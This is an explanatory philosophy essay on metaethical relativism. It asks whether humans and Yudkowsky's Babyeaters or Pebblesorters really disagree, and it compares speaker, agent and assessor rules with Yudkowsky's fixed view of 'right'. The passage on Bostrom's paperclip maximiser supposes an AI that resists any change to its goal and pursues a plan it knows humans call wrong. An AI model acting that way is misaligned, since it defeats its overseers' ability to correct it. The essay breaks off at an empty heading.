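# Moral Words Indexed to Kinds of Agent, and Whether Agents with Different Values Can Disagree

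## The question, the examples and the terms needed

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies moral language and moral judgement, including what words such as "right" and "wrong" mean, whether claims that use them can be true, and what would make those claims true. Which acts are right is a question for ethics proper. One old problem in metaethics concerns parties whose values differ so deeply that no further information would reconcile them. Some philosophers answer that a moral word always depends, openly or not, on somebody's standard, meaning the rule or ranking by which an agent judges acts and outcomes. On that view, two parties with different standards may be talking about different things when they seem to disagree.

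The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate points in metaethics. In it, a human starship meets the Babyeaters, an alien species that eats nearly all of its own children and regards this as a sacred duty. Suppose a human says "Eating the children is wrong", and a Babyeater, through a translator, says "Eating the children is right". Do they contradict each other, meaning that their claims cannot both be true?

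The natural first answer is "yes", because both sentences are about the same act and one looks like the denial of the other. The human means that nobody should eat those children, even on that planet, and not only that it would be wrong for humans to do so. She would hear "it's right for them" as a refusal to take her seriously. In the story, when one crew member starts to say that humans cannot impose their standards on the aliens, another slaps him.

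The case that humans and Babyeaters do not disagree starts with the aliens' vocabulary. In the novella's first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the ship's specialist in alien psychology reports that the Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and that the same symbol means both "wrong" and "mercy". If that is all the words mean, a Babyeater who says that eating children is good has said something close to a truism, which no human disputes. Nor is either side obviously missing a fact, since the Babyeaters know that the children are conscious and do not want to die. When an officer asks whether the crew could convince the aliens that they are wrong, a colleague replies that he doesn't think it works that way. If no fact could settle the quarrel, the two sides seem to be talking about different subjects.

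But the report about the alien dictionary is weaker evidence than it seems. A word's literal make-up rarely determines what it means now (English "right" once meant "straight"), and the crew is relying on a translation program whose reported confidence is 70 per cent.

### Three imagined agents

The Babyeaters are one of three invented agents that recur in this debate. The three differ in how much they have in common with human moral life, so an argument that works for one may fail for another.

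The Pebblesorters come from an earlier fable by Yudkowsky, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). They care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, and their philosophers hold that eating, mating and trade are justified only as means to that end. A heap is correct when it contains a prime number of pebbles, so heaps of 7, 13, 23 and 29 are correct and heaps of 8 and 9 are not. Yudkowsky never states this rule, and neither do the Pebblesorters, who judge by intuition. They still argue about heaps, persuading one another with examples. They have fought wars over large heaps and have come to reject some that they once built with pride. Some of them, the Heap Relativists, suggest that opinion about heaps has only ever drifted at random and that apparent progress is an illusion.

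So the Pebblesorters' practice outwardly resembles human morality in form, with features such as intuitions that no stated principle yet explains and regret over past mistakes. But its subject matter is almost entirely different, since nothing in the fable suggests that a Pebblesorter cares about suffering or fairness, except where these affect the heaps.

The Babyeaters are much closer to us. The ship's specialist explains how they evolved. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of offspring at a time, took up a kind of farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and kept the tribe's young together in a pen. Each parent gained by putting more children into the pen, but the tribe could not feed them all, and more survived if the adults culled them. Tribes therefore punished any parent who hid a child or favoured their own. The emotions that enforced this first great norm later developed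 into honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe, much the same moral sentiments that humans have.

The details of the story keep the reader from dismissing the Babyeaters as unfeeling. Parents love the children they eat, and they consider the act noble because it requires overcoming that love. The children have full-sized brains, and they talk, protest and run away. Once the species had the technology to prevent all births but one, it chose not to use it. Babyeaters believe that fiction exists to stimulate the moral instincts, so all their stories concern sacrifice and loss. They do science, and from it they learned that a person can be wrong through lack of evidence rather than wickedness. In their last war, the users of science killed everyone else. They have no concept of forgiveness. The specialist thinks that if humans persuaded them that they had committed so great a wrong, they would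 hunt down and exterminate themselves.

Later in the novella, the Babyeaters also send the humans a long and carefully composed text urging them to eat their own children. They give reasons they expect any species to accept, namely that heavier selection among offspring speeds up evolution and that every species has an interest in surviving. The specialist is unimpressed, since the aliens were eating babies for millions of years before they had heard of evolution. But the attempt is evidence against the dictionary entry, because a speaker whose word for "good" meant only "child-eating" would have no need to argue that child-eating is good.

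The paperclip maximiser is the most alien of the three examples, and the simplest. In an early statement of it, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligent machine whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and that would resist any attempt to change that goal. He was warning readers not to assume that artificial minds must share human motives, or even have a humanlike psychology. Yudkowsky gives a more exact definition in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the wiki of the forum LessWrong that others have also edited. The agent chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and its utility function (the formula by which it scores outcomes) is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts. Two paperclips that each last ten seconds score 20 in total,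 and one that lasts thirty seconds scores 30, so the agent prefers the single clip.

Like humans, such an agent can act rationally. It has beliefs, makes plans, does whatever science helps it make paperclips, and can be mistaken about which action will produce the most. It has no reason to change its goal, because it would expect fewer paperclips if it did. Its definition doesn't require it to feel guilt, blame anyone, justify itself to others or wonder whether paperclips are worth making. It might learn to praise and blame people to influence their behavior, but only as a means of getting more paperclips. So unlike with the Babyeaters, it is an open question whether this agent has anything that deserves to be called ethics.

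### What a word is true of, and whose standard it depends on

A word's extension is the set of things it is true of. The extension of "prime" is the set of numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, and the Pebblesorters' word "correct" is true of exactly the heaps that contain a prime number of pebbles. A word's practical role is what people use it to do, such as guide choices, praise, blame or justify. "Correct" and "prime" differ in practical role. A Pebblesorter who learns that a heap of 2,377 pebbles is correct has a reason to start collecting pebbles, but a mathematician who learns that 2,377 is prime has no such reason. "Correct" therefore resembles "prime" in extension and the human word "right" in practical role, and a translator has to decide which resemblance matters more.

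Predicates also differ in how many things they apply to at once. "Prime" is a one-place predicate because it describes one number at a time. "Taller than" is a two-place predicate because it relates two people. Filling one of its places produces a one-place predicate, such as "taller than Ann". "Tall" looks like a one-place predicate, but using it relies on a comparison that usually goes unstated. For example, a girl can be tall for a six-year-old and short for a basketball player.

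The word "wrong" may be like "tall" in depending on an unstated standard. A comment on the LessWrong post *An attempt in layman's language to explain the metaethics* expresses this idea as a function V with two inputs, a species and the thing judged. The function becomes primality when the species is "Pebblesorters" and morality when it is "humans". An indexed predicate is a moral word whose application depends on whose standard is meant, as in "wrong by human standards". The value-holder, meaning whoever has the standard, could be a species, a culture or a single person. The notation leaves open whether the ordinary English word "wrong" takes its standard from each conversation or names the function with "humans" already filled in.

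Ordinary language has many words of the first kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* gives "I" as the typical example: what a speaker says with "I am hungry" depends on who is speaking. The philosopher James Beebe builds a useful set of contrasts on this. Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, compares three pairs of sentences:

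- "The number 2,377 is prime" and "The number 2,377 is not prime" can never both be true, whoever says them and wherever.
- "I am an epistemologist" and "I am not an epistemologist" can both be true if different people say them, because "I" contributes a different person each time.
- "January is a winter month" and "January is not a winter month" can both be true if one speaker is in the northern hemisphere and the other in the southern.

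Beebe treats the winter case as a separate phenomenon. He argues that "winter month" means a month in the coldest season of the year wherever it is used, and that only the local circumstances against which one checks the claim vary. A sceptic could reply that the sentence contains an unspoken "here", which would make it more like the case of "I". The upshot for the human and the Babyeater is similar on either reading, since two people can utter a sentence and its apparent denial and both be right.

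A shifting predicate is a moral word that depends on a standard that changes with the speaker, the agent judged or the person assessing the claim. In the simplest version, the standard is the speaker's. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this version with the sentence "One should not engage in premarital sex", which on this account amounts to "According to my moral code, one should not engage in premarital sex". He adds that the account has well-known problems.

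This kind of shifting is easy to confuse with another, in which an expression's reference changes with the situation being described, including situations that are not actual. If Ann is the tallest person in the room, then "the tallest person in the room" refers to Ann, but if she had stayed at home, the tallest person in the room would have been Bob. The name "Ann" does not shift in this way, so a story about how Ann might have been short is still about Ann. A word can shift in one of these ways but not the other. "I" refers to different people when different people say it, but when Beebe uses it to describe possible worlds in which he chose a musical career, it still refers to him.

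For moral words, the distinction matters when values change. Suppose that every human came to have the Babyeaters' desires. If "right" means "whatever humans value at the time", eating children would become right. If "right" refers to the particular standard that humans have now, eating children would stay wrong, and humans would merely have stopped caring. A fixed predicate meets a stricter condition than a name like "Ann" needs to. It depends on one particular standard, whoever uses the word and whatever anyone comes to value. "Prime" is fixed in both ways. The number 8 would not become prime if all the Pebblesorters came to value heaps of 8, and a Babyeater who calls 2,377 prime makes the same claim as a human who does. Yudkowsky thinks that "right" is fixed in this way too.

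### Meaning, disagreement and authority

The question of whether the human and the Babyeater "really disagree" could mean any of three things, and answering it in one sense does not settle it in the others.

One question about language is what the two words mean and whether they mean the same thing. The evidence includes which acts the Babyeaters apply their word to and how they use it when they praise, punish or argue. The answer determines whether the two speakers have made contradictory claims.

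Whether the parties disagree is a broader question, because "disagree" has several senses and saying only that two parties disagree leaves open which is meant. Even if their words differ in meaning and both have said something true, the human still wants to rescue the children and the Babyeater still wants to eat them, and they cannot both succeed. This is a clash of attitudes, a conflict between aims or plans that cannot all be carried out, and it can exist whether or not any claims contradict each other. A substantive disagreement is one that remains after each side understands the other. Some arguments are not substantive in this sense, such as one between an American and an Englishman about whether biscuits go with gravy, which ends once they understand each other's words. Beebe uses "disagree" for the activity in which speakers can appropriately reject each other's claims by saying "No".

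The remaining question is whether either standard has authority over what the other party does. Equal authority is the thesis that no standard has a better claim than another to direct what anyone does. This thesis does not follow from the fact that both parties speak truly. Two lawyers can truly report that an act is legal in one country and illegal in its neighbour, even if one of the countries has monstrous laws that nobody ought to obey. The opposite thesis does not follow from the fact that two claims contradict each other either. Beebe points out that if two people in the United States argue about which side of the road to drive on, one of them is mistaken, although only a convention makes it so. Their claims contradict each other, yet no one thinks the rule would bind a driver in London.

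Both camps of Pebblesorters conflate these questions. The Heap Relativists observe that artificial minds might reach different verdicts about heaps, and conclude that such minds would be "no righter or wronger than us". Their opponents are sure that a heap of 8 is incorrect, and conclude that any sufficiently powerful mind would see this at a glance and act on it. The paperclip maximiser is a counterexample to the opponents' inference. It could learn exactly how humans use the word "wrong", agree that its plan for the Earth is wrong in that sense, and still carry out the plan.

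## Words that shift with the speaker, the agent judged or the assessor

One proposal is that speakers should always specify whose standard they mean, as a paperclip maximiser does when it agrees that its plan is wrong "in the human sense". Each speaker would attach a subscript naming the value-holder to words like "should" and "wrong", as in "should-human", "should-Babyeater" or "wrong-human". "Eating the children is wrong-human" is then true if and only if the human standard forbids eating the children, and the rule for any other subscript has the same form. The subscript fills the first of the two places in the function V from the LessWrong comment.

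The subscript shows whose standard applies, separately from who is speaking and whose conduct is being judged. A Babyeater should-human let the children live, and a human should-Babyeater eat his own children. Both statements stay true whoever makes them, so a word with an explicit subscript doesn't shift between speakers. This doesn't settle what people mean by the ordinary word, which has no subscript. Philosophers who think the ordinary word does shift disagree about whether its standard comes from the speaker, the agent judged or the assessor.

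### The speaker's standard

The philosopher James Dreier argued in *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990) that what a moral word picks out depends on the speaker. He started from internalism, the thesis that nobody can accept a moral judgment without having a motivating reason. If this connection is part of accepting a moral judgment, a theory of moral acceptance has to explain it. Speaker relativism does so by tying the word to the speaker's motives. If "wrong", when you say it, picks out a property of acts that you disapprove of (or would disapprove of under ideal conditions for knowledge), that explains why you tend to avoid what you call wrong.

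The argument can persuade only those who accept internalism. The paperclip maximiser seems to be a counterexample to internalism, since it can call its plan wrong and have no motivation to abandon it. But an internalist can reply that the maximiser is only reporting how humans use the word "wrong".

Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, makes the view precise using the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between character and content. An expression's character is what you have to know to understand it, and its content is what it expresses on a given occasion. The word "I" has a single character, but its content varies with the speaker. For "wrong", the relevant part of the context is the speaker's moral system, which assigns each moral word an extension in every possible world. Someone who says "x is wrong" therefore speaks truly if and only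 if x belongs to the extension that their moral system gives to "wrong".

On this view there are no distinctively moral facts. Dreier imagines a committed utilitarian, Alastair, who says that imprisoning an innocent person is sometimes permissible. Alastair is ascribing to the imprisonment the property of being among the options that maximise happiness, which anyone could describe without moral words. Only the way he says and thinks this is moral, much as "It rained yesterday" states the same fact as a sentence that gives the date. A Babyeater who calls eating children right would likewise be stating an ordinary fact about it, which a human need not deny.

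Dreier takes it as data that he and Alastair disagree when he says "Withdrawing from Iraq is not wrong" and Alastair says that it is. They intend to disagree, and Dreier finds it implausible for a theorist to tell them they have failed. But if each has his own moral system, the speaker rule makes their claims as compatible as Beebe's pair of sentences about being an epistemologist.

Dreier mentions a partial defence of speaker relativism. Two people in different spots can still disagree about whether something is "here" if they are using the word for a region that includes them both. Perhaps "wrong" similarly refers to whatever standard the parties have in common. Beebe defends a similar view, in which the standards in place in a conversation fix the content of its moral words. On this view, many arguments between neighbours may be real disagreements. But it makes matters worse for the human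 and the Babyeater, because they have no common standard that covers the children. Beebe accepts that when people in a conversation agree too little, their moral claims may have no determinate content, so on his view the two might not even succeed in saying something true.

### The agent's standard

Suppose instead that the standard belongs to whoever acts. In the simplest version, "It is wrong of A to do x" is true if and only if A's own standard forbids x. The human and the Babyeater would then both be talking about the Babyeaters' standard. They would contradict each other, and the human would be mistaken. She refuses to accept this "it's right for them" view.

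The rule also goes further than the point that different people have different duties. In Harman's (1978) example, Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, but both may be subject to one overriding principle, such as driving on the side that law and custom designate. Relativism about agents requires a difference in ultimate demands, which are demands on an agent that no further moral demand on that agent explains.

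The philosopher Gilbert Harman had already defended a more complicated view in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), reissued in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015). The view covers only what he calls inner judgments, judgments that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. He does not extend it to judgments that a person is evil or an institution unjust, and he neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others.

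According to Harman, an inner judgment implies that the agent has reasons to act in the way recommended. The speaker also endorses those reasons and assumes that the audience does too. Harman thinks reasons to act come from an agent's goals, desires or intentions. He acknowledges that he is assuming, not arguing, that rationality alone can't supply them. A follower of Kant would reject that assumption.

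Given that assumption, Harman treats the moral "ought" as a predicate with four places, Ought(A, D, C, M). A is the agent, D a type of act, C the considerations in view, and M a set of motivating attitudes. The formula means roughly that, given that A has attitudes M and given considerations C, the best reasons support A's doing D. The place for C is uncontroversial. For example, considering that you promised, you ought to attend the board meeting, but considering that you are the only surviving relative, you ought to go to the funeral. M makes the view relativist. It normally consists of attitudes that the speaker, the agent and the audience share.

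Harman also hypothesises that those attitudes are intentions to keep to an implicit agreement, which each person has on the understanding that the others intend the same. His evidence is that most people consider the duty not to harm others stronger than the duty to help them. He argues that bargaining between people of unequal power would produce this difference, since everyone gains from a ban on harm but the rich and strong would lose from a strong duty of mutual aid. The philosopher Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, passes on an objection from Christopher New that weakens this evidence. Someone strong but poor has little to fear from a weak, rich neighbour and could take his wealth, so he would not gain from a ban on harm.

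In Harman's example closest to the Babyeaters, intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth. They care nothing for human life or happiness, and the fact that an act would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. He makes the same claim about a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect only members of the "family" and has been assigned to kill a bank manager, Ortcutt. The employee would just laugh if someone argued that he ought not to do it.

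On Harman's account, these judgments sound odd because the agent does not feel the force of the considerations behind them, not because the crime is so severe. He finds "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" too weak, since he supposes that Hitler did not feel that force. A similar remark about Stalin seems less strange to him if one imagines that Stalin did feel it and killed millions reluctantly and in anguish, to prevent something he thought worse.

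Harman still lets us say a lot about the invaders. We may call them terrible enemies, and we may resist or even destroy them. We may say that it ought not to be the case that they attack, which evaluates a situation. We may also say "What they did was wrong", which evaluates the act, but "It was wrong of them to do it", which relates the act to the agent, is out of place. And we may describe a morality that we don't share, as when a human says "As a Babyeater, one ought to eat one's children". Harman counts this as an "inverted commas" use of "ought", which does not express the speaker's own moral judgment.

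This means that the human's sentence "Eating the children is wrong" has two readings. Taken as a verdict on the act, it is acceptable, and Harman's thesis is silent about what makes it true. Taken as "It is wrong of the Babyeaters to eat the children", it requires attitudes M that she, her listeners and the Babyeaters all have and that tell against eating children. If no such attitudes exist, then nothing fits the fourth place, and the sentence offers no complete claim to assess. Harman's complaint about such a sentence is that it misuses language, so the natural entry for it in a table is "neither true nor false". (Beebe remarks that it isn't straightforward to say whether Harman's paper belongs with the theories on which moral words shift in content.)

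Harman's comparison of two societies with hereditary slavery bears on whether we can say that it is wrong of the Babyeaters to eat their children, when we can't make that kind of judgment about the invaders. In the first society, parts of the shared moral understanding, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves, but a myth that slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. We can say that it was wrong of those owners to keep slaves. In the second, nothing in the shared understanding counts against slavery, so we can say only that slavery there is unjust and ought not to exist. Harman thinks the second kind of society is unlikely, because treating people differently according to birth is arbitrary and people who reason about what to do try to make their attitudes cohere. The Babyeaters love their children, which gives a human critic something to appeal to. But their practice doesn't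 depend on a myth, since they know that the children are conscious, and their norm honours parents precisely for overcoming love. They seem closer to the second society, though the novella doesn't settle the question.

Lomasky rejects the idea that these judgments are defective. It would be senseless to tell a station wagon that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, because a car can't respond to any "ought". But the gangster can respond to one, since he would understand and agree if someone told him that he ought to kill Ortcutt. Lomasky infers that "You ought not to kill Ortcutt" must also be well formed, because the denial of a meaningful statement is meaningful. A defender of Harman could resist this step, because "You ought not to kill him" is stronger than the denial of "You ought to kill him".

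Lomasky's other example is harder to answer. An ardent Kantian, horrified by murder but convinced that contracts bind, asks you whether the gangster should go through with the killing. It would be sensible and useful to reply, "He ought not to kill Ortcutt." Lomasky concludes that the sentence sounds odd when said to the gangster only because there is no point in saying it to him. When the human crew discuss the Babyeaters among themselves, they are in the same position as you and the Kantian, and their claims about what the aliens ought to do don't sound like a misuse of English.

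Harman continued to rely on the intuition in a later paper, *Relativism Truth and Testing*, which describes asking students about invulnerable Martians who have "no reason whatsoever" to refrain from harming humans. In one kind of exchange, the student answers that it would not be morally wrong of the Martians to harm humans. This answer depends largely on the wording, because a student who thinks that "wrong" implies a reason not to act will give it whether or not she believes that morality depends on agreements.

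### The assessor's standard

The philosophers Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane hold that the content of a claim stays the same for both parties while its truth varies. They start from taste, humour and probability more often than from morality. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, observes that people differ so much about what is delicious or funny that, if these matters were wholly objective, most of us would have to be taste-blind or humour-blind. But if "Carrots are delicious" only meant that the speaker likes them, someone who denied it would not be disagreeing with anyone.

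Dreier calls the alternative "genuine relativism", a term he takes from Kölbel. To make it seem less strange, he points to claims whose truth already varies while their content stays the same. "The United States has a black President" was true when he wrote in 2009. If Dolley Madison once said that the country had never had one, she was right at the time, and we can comfortably say that what she said used to be true but no longer is. A genuine relativist holds that truth can also depend on a standard. The same claim, that apples are delicious, is true relative to one standard of taste and false relative to another.

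In MacFarlane's version, the standard that matters is the assessor's. Accepting a claim is accurate, as assessed by some person, if and only if the claim is true given the speaker's world and the assessor's standard. MacFarlane wrote this rule for taste, and Beebe notes that he has given moral relativism less attention, but the rule is easy to apply to moral claims. "Eating the children is wrong" is true as assessed by a given person if and only if that person's standard forbids eating the children, no matter who says it.

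Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, imagines that Tim calls stewed rhubarb delicious and Paul denies it, each correctly by his own taste. An onlooker may want to say that neither is making any kind of mistake. Wright suggests that this fits popular ideas of relativism better than MacFarlane's view does, since an onlooker who follows MacFarlane's rule and has a taste in rhubarb must side with Tim or Paul. Beebe makes the same point about a third party who judges a moral dispute. The speaker rule permits any combination of verdicts, including that both claims are true. Under the assessor rule, one claim is true and the other false, unless the third party has no settled standard on the matter, in which case neither has a truth value.

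### The Babyeater case under each rule

The table below assumes that the human standard forbids eating the children and the Babyeater standard doesn't, that the translator is right to use "wrong" for the alien word, and that the Babyeaters lack the kind of motive Harman requires. The table uses "not wrong" instead of "right" to make the Babyeater's reply an explicit denial.

| Whose standard | Human's claim | Babyeater's denial | Truth of each | Contradictory? |
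|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscripts, each party using its own | "It is wrong-human" | "It is not wrong-Babyeater" | Both true | No |
| Subscripts, both using the human one | "It is wrong-human" | "It is not wrong-human" | Human's true, Babyeater's false | Yes |
| The speaker's | "It is wrong" | "It is not wrong" | Both true | No |
| The agent's, simple rule | "It is wrong of them" | "It is not wrong of us" | Human's false, Babyeater's true | Yes |
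| The agent's, Harman's rule | "It is wrong of them" | "It is not wrong of us", said to other Babyeaters | Human's neither true nor false, Babyeater's true | No |
| The assessor's, a human assessing | "It is wrong" | "It is not wrong" | Human's true, Babyeater's false | Yes |
| The assessor's, a Babyeater assessing | "It is wrong" | "It is not wrong" | Human's false, Babyeater's true | Yes |

In the row for Harman, the Babyeater must be talking to other Babyeaters. If it were talking to the human, its audience would not share the relevant attitudes, so its remark would also be out of place unless it specified whose understanding it meant.

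The Babyeater could also deny that eating children is wrong-human, but it would then be mistaken about human values, and the Babyeaters in the story show no sign of that mistake. With subscripts, then, the parties can contradict each other only if one of them misunderstands the other's standard.

### Three tests

People who disagree about morals say things like "What you said is false". Under the assessor rule, a human can say this when a Babyeater claims that eating children isn't wrong, and she will be right by her own assessment. With subscripts she can't, because it is true that eating children isn't wrong-Babyeater. At best she can say "True, but I don't care". The Babyeater's claim is also true under the speaker rule, but the wording doesn't show this, so she will say "That's false" because she takes the alien's "wrong" to mean what hers does. Under Harman's rule, she can make no inner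 judgment that opposes the Babyeater's, though she can say that the practice ought not to exist. Under the simple agent rule, the Babyeater is the one entitled to say "That's false" to her.

Reports of belief are a separate test of whether "wrong" shifts with the speaker as "here" does, because the person reporting uses her own words for what someone else thinks. Dreier illustrates the difficulty with a phone call to his wife, Johanna, about a missing tax form. She is sure it's not here (where she is), so he concludes that it must be here (where he is). He can't sum this up as "I think the form is here but Johanna thinks it is not here". By contrast, "We think it's wrong but they think it isn't" is an ordinary sentence, and probably the first one most people would use to describe the situation. If "wrong" worked like "here", that sentence would be defective in the same way as the one about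 the form.

With subscripts, we can accurately report that we think it is wrong-human and they think it isn't wrong-Babyeater. But these beliefs are compatible, so nothing justifies joining them with "but". Harman can treat the Babyeaters' half of the report as an inverted-commas use, in which "wrong" refers to their understanding instead of ours, but this loses the contrast too. The simple agent rule and the assessor rule both handle the report easily, because under either rule, one party believes the claim that the other disbelieves.

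Speaker relativists can agree with most people that eating children would be wrong even if we came to like it. A moral system, as Dreier defines it, covers every possible world, including those in which humans enjoy eating children. A speaker today applies today's system to such a world and truly says that eating children would still be wrong there. This would not be true if "wrong" meant "disapproved of by me", since in that world the speaker does not disapprove. But Alastair's "permissible" picks out acts that maximise happiness, and whether an act does that doesn't depend on what he approves of.

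The assessor rule gives the same answer for the same reason, since the person who assesses the conditional applies her present standard. With subscripts, the answer depends on whether "human" refers to the standard humans have now, which makes "wrong-human" a fixed predicate, or to whatever standard they have at the time. The simple agent rule gives "yes", because the agents' own standard would have changed. Under Harman's rule, humans who had lost every motive against eating children would be in the same position as the invaders. We could call that future terrible and say that it ought not to come about, but we could not say that it would be wrong of those people to eat their children.

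After such a change, the speaker rule and the assessor rule give different verdicts on what earlier humans said. Under the speaker rule, the changed humans would say that eating children is right, and that their ancestors spoke truly when they called it wrong. Under the assessor rule, they would say that their ancestors were mistaken. People who have changed their moral views usually talk in the second way. Few people who came to think slavery wrong would say that their earlier defence of it was true when they gave it.

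### Does a shared claim make the disagreement real?

The assessor rule fits how people talk better than its rivals do, though it may not explain the disagreement. Its obvious advantage is that one party accepts exactly what the other rejects, but MacFarlane agrees that this isn't enough for them to disagree. Suppose one person accepts at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and another rejects the same claim at 3 p.m. If the claim's truth varies with time, they have not disagreed, because each was concerned with a different moment.

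So MacFarlane adds the condition that the acceptance and the rejection can't both be accurate, as assessed from a single context. The human and the Babyeater meet this condition because each assesses only their own claim as accurate, and no one with a settled standard can count both as accurate. In his comments on Baghramian and Coliva's book *Relativism*, MacFarlane calls this stronger than a case in which one person simply couldn't hold both beliefs together. The two parties can agree that if one of their assertions is accurate, the other is not.

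Kölbel's explanation is instead that everyone has a perspective and ought not to believe what isn't true relative to it, so I can't accept what you said without changing my mind. Dreier endorses a reply by Ragnar Francén, who considers Kant and Smart (a utilitarian) arguing about punishing an innocent man. Each man's assertion concerns his own moral perspective, so the two might fully agree that the punishment is wrong relative to one perspective and not wrong relative to the other. Speaker relativists had the parties making different claims, and Francén thinks Kölbel only moves the problem by having them make one claim about different moralities.

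That reply is less effective against MacFarlane, since he has each assessor judge both assertions by one standard. Dreier answers him with an example that uses the word "nearby". Someone in Canberra thinks that Sydney is nearby, and someone in Boston thinks that it isn't. We could treat "Sydney is nearby" as a claim whose truth depends on the assessor's location, and define accuracy accordingly. The two thoughts then can't both be accurate as assessed from Boston, so MacFarlane's condition counts them as a disagreement, although the two people obviously don't disagree.

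The formal side of the theory can't fix this. Dreier shows that speaker relativists and genuine relativists assign practically the same mathematical object to a moral sentence, a function that takes a standard and returns ordinary truth conditions. Speaker relativists call this function the sentence's character, and genuine relativists call it the content. The difference matters only if it shows up in what people do with the sentences.

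MacFarlane (2005) accepts this burden. He explains truth relative to an assessor through its role in the norms of assertion, rather than defining it. You may challenge an assertion when you have good grounds to think it inaccurate relative to your own context. The speaker meets the challenge by showing that the assertion is accurate relative to the context in which he answers. Assertions using "nearby" don't follow these norms, so the Canberra case is not a counterexample to the full theory.

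Dreier replies that people could follow the norms and still not disagree. He imagines a person with a headache who asserts "It is throbby in here". You have no headache, so you find the assertion inaccurate and challenge it. The speaker groans and holds his head, which shows that the assertion was accurate from his perspective. You have both followed the norms, but there is no intelligible sense in which you disagree. Marques (2013), in *Relative Correctness*, goes further and argues that no one can make sense of a practice of asserting things whose truth depends on the assessor.

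MacFarlane also explains why people would want such a practice. Challenging each other produces an uncomfortable feeling of controversy, which encourages people to bring their attitudes into line. This explains why we don't argue this way about what is nearby, since talking can't bring our locations together. Talking is also unlikely to change the Babyeaters' attitudes, so the explanation gives us little reason to argue this way with them, though a practice that developed among humans might carry over to aliens out of habit. Dreier objects that the explanation is backwards, because I feel challenged by your attitude only if I already see it as in disagreement with mine, and that is what he wanted explained.

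His objection seems right to me as applied to the formal theory, but the Babyeater case, unlike the headache case, involves a clash of attitudes over what happens to the children. That clash exists under every row of the table, including those in which both parties speak truly, so the assessor rule can't be its source.

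## Words fixed to one standard: "right" and "p-right"

Yudkowsky thinks the standard behind "wrong" never varies, whereas every rule in the table lets it vary with a subscript, the speaker, the agent or the assessor. On his view, "right" names one standard, which happens to motivate humans, and the Pebblesorters' word names a different one. He writes their vocabulary with a prefix, as in "p-right", "p-should" and "p-better".

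"P-right" means roughly "conducive to prime-numbered heaps". The prefix looks like a subscript but doesn't stand for a value-holder, so a full definition of the word would not mention Pebblesorters. Likewise, a full definition of "right" would mention survival, happiness, justice and much else, but not the fact that humans care about them, so "right" is not short for "right by human standards".

### What "right" stands for

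Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, approaches the human word "right" through a much simpler case, a planning machine that saves children's lives. The machine searches forward from its available actions and marks every situation it could reach. It also searches backward from situations in which a child survives and marks everything that leads to them. When the two searches meet, the machine has a plan and carries it out. Suppose a child is lying on a railway track, a switch stops the train, a string flips the switch and a button pulls the string. The mark "leads to the child living" spreads back from the child's survival to the button.

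Human "should" also carries back from outcomes to the actions that bring them about. If we should save the child, then other things being equal we should press the button. But human "should" depends on much more than one child's survival, including who lived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was done, and other things that nobody could list in full. It also depends on the moral arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. Yudkowsky recommends the philosopher William Frankena's list as a partial inventory. It includes knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

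*The Meaning of Right* uses an example to show that rightness need not be a fact about brains just because brains calculate it. Imagine that your brain automatically labelled any group of objects with the remainder left after dividing their number by five. A group of 17 would look "remainder-2-ish" to you, and so would a group of 2, even if you couldn't count and had no idea what your neurons were doing. You would be correct that the 17 objects have remainder 2, and this is a fact about the objects, though you would be mistaken if you thought of the remainder as an extra physical ingredient, like an electric charge.

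### The argument that nobody disagrees

A Pebblesorter who sees a heap of 38 pebbles will conclude that one p-should split it into two heaps of 19. A human will think this a waste of an afternoon. Yudkowsky holds that, once they understand each other's words, both can accept all of these statements:

- Sorting pebbles into prime heaps is p-right, but it isn't right.
- Music is p-pointless, but it isn't pointless.
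- Humans are better than Pebblesorters, because humans care about sentient lives.
- Pebblesorters are p-better than humans, because Pebblesorters care about heaps.

He argues that the two species don't disagree, because parties disagree only if they give different answers to the same question, and "Is it right?" and "Is it p-right?" are different questions. So when the human calls music right and the Pebblesorter calls it p-pointless, they have not disagreed.

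Yudkowsky supports the first premise by comparing the Pebblesorters to natural selection, which favours whatever spreads genes. Under natural selection, old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out, and nothing has evolved to numb the pain of a dying gazelle. We may find this appalling, but natural selection has no rival opinion about what is good and can't be argued into agreeing with us. One commenter answered that a fox and a rabbit do seem to disagree when they meet, since each has its own idea of where the rabbit should be. But this is only a clash of attitudes, and Yudkowsky can accept that humans and Pebblesorters clash in this way and might even go to war over the galaxy.

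The comparison gives less support to the second premise, because natural selection has no beliefs and makes no claims, while the Pebblesorters argue, cite examples and regret their mistakes. Whether they are asking a different question from ours depends on how we should translate their word. A critic pointed out that the same reasoning could turn a moral dispute with Spaniards into a translation error.

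Yudkowsky says that humans really are better than Pebblesorters, that he isn't joking, and that he means by "better" what everyone else means. He doesn't say only that humans are better by human lights and Pebblesorters by Pebblesorter lights, though someone who accepts both premises might expect him to. "Better by human lights" describes how conduct relates to a human standard, but on his account "better" describes only the conduct. In the same way, "19 is prime" is a claim about a number, whereas "Pebblesorters approve of 19" is a claim about Pebblesorters.

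### The pill

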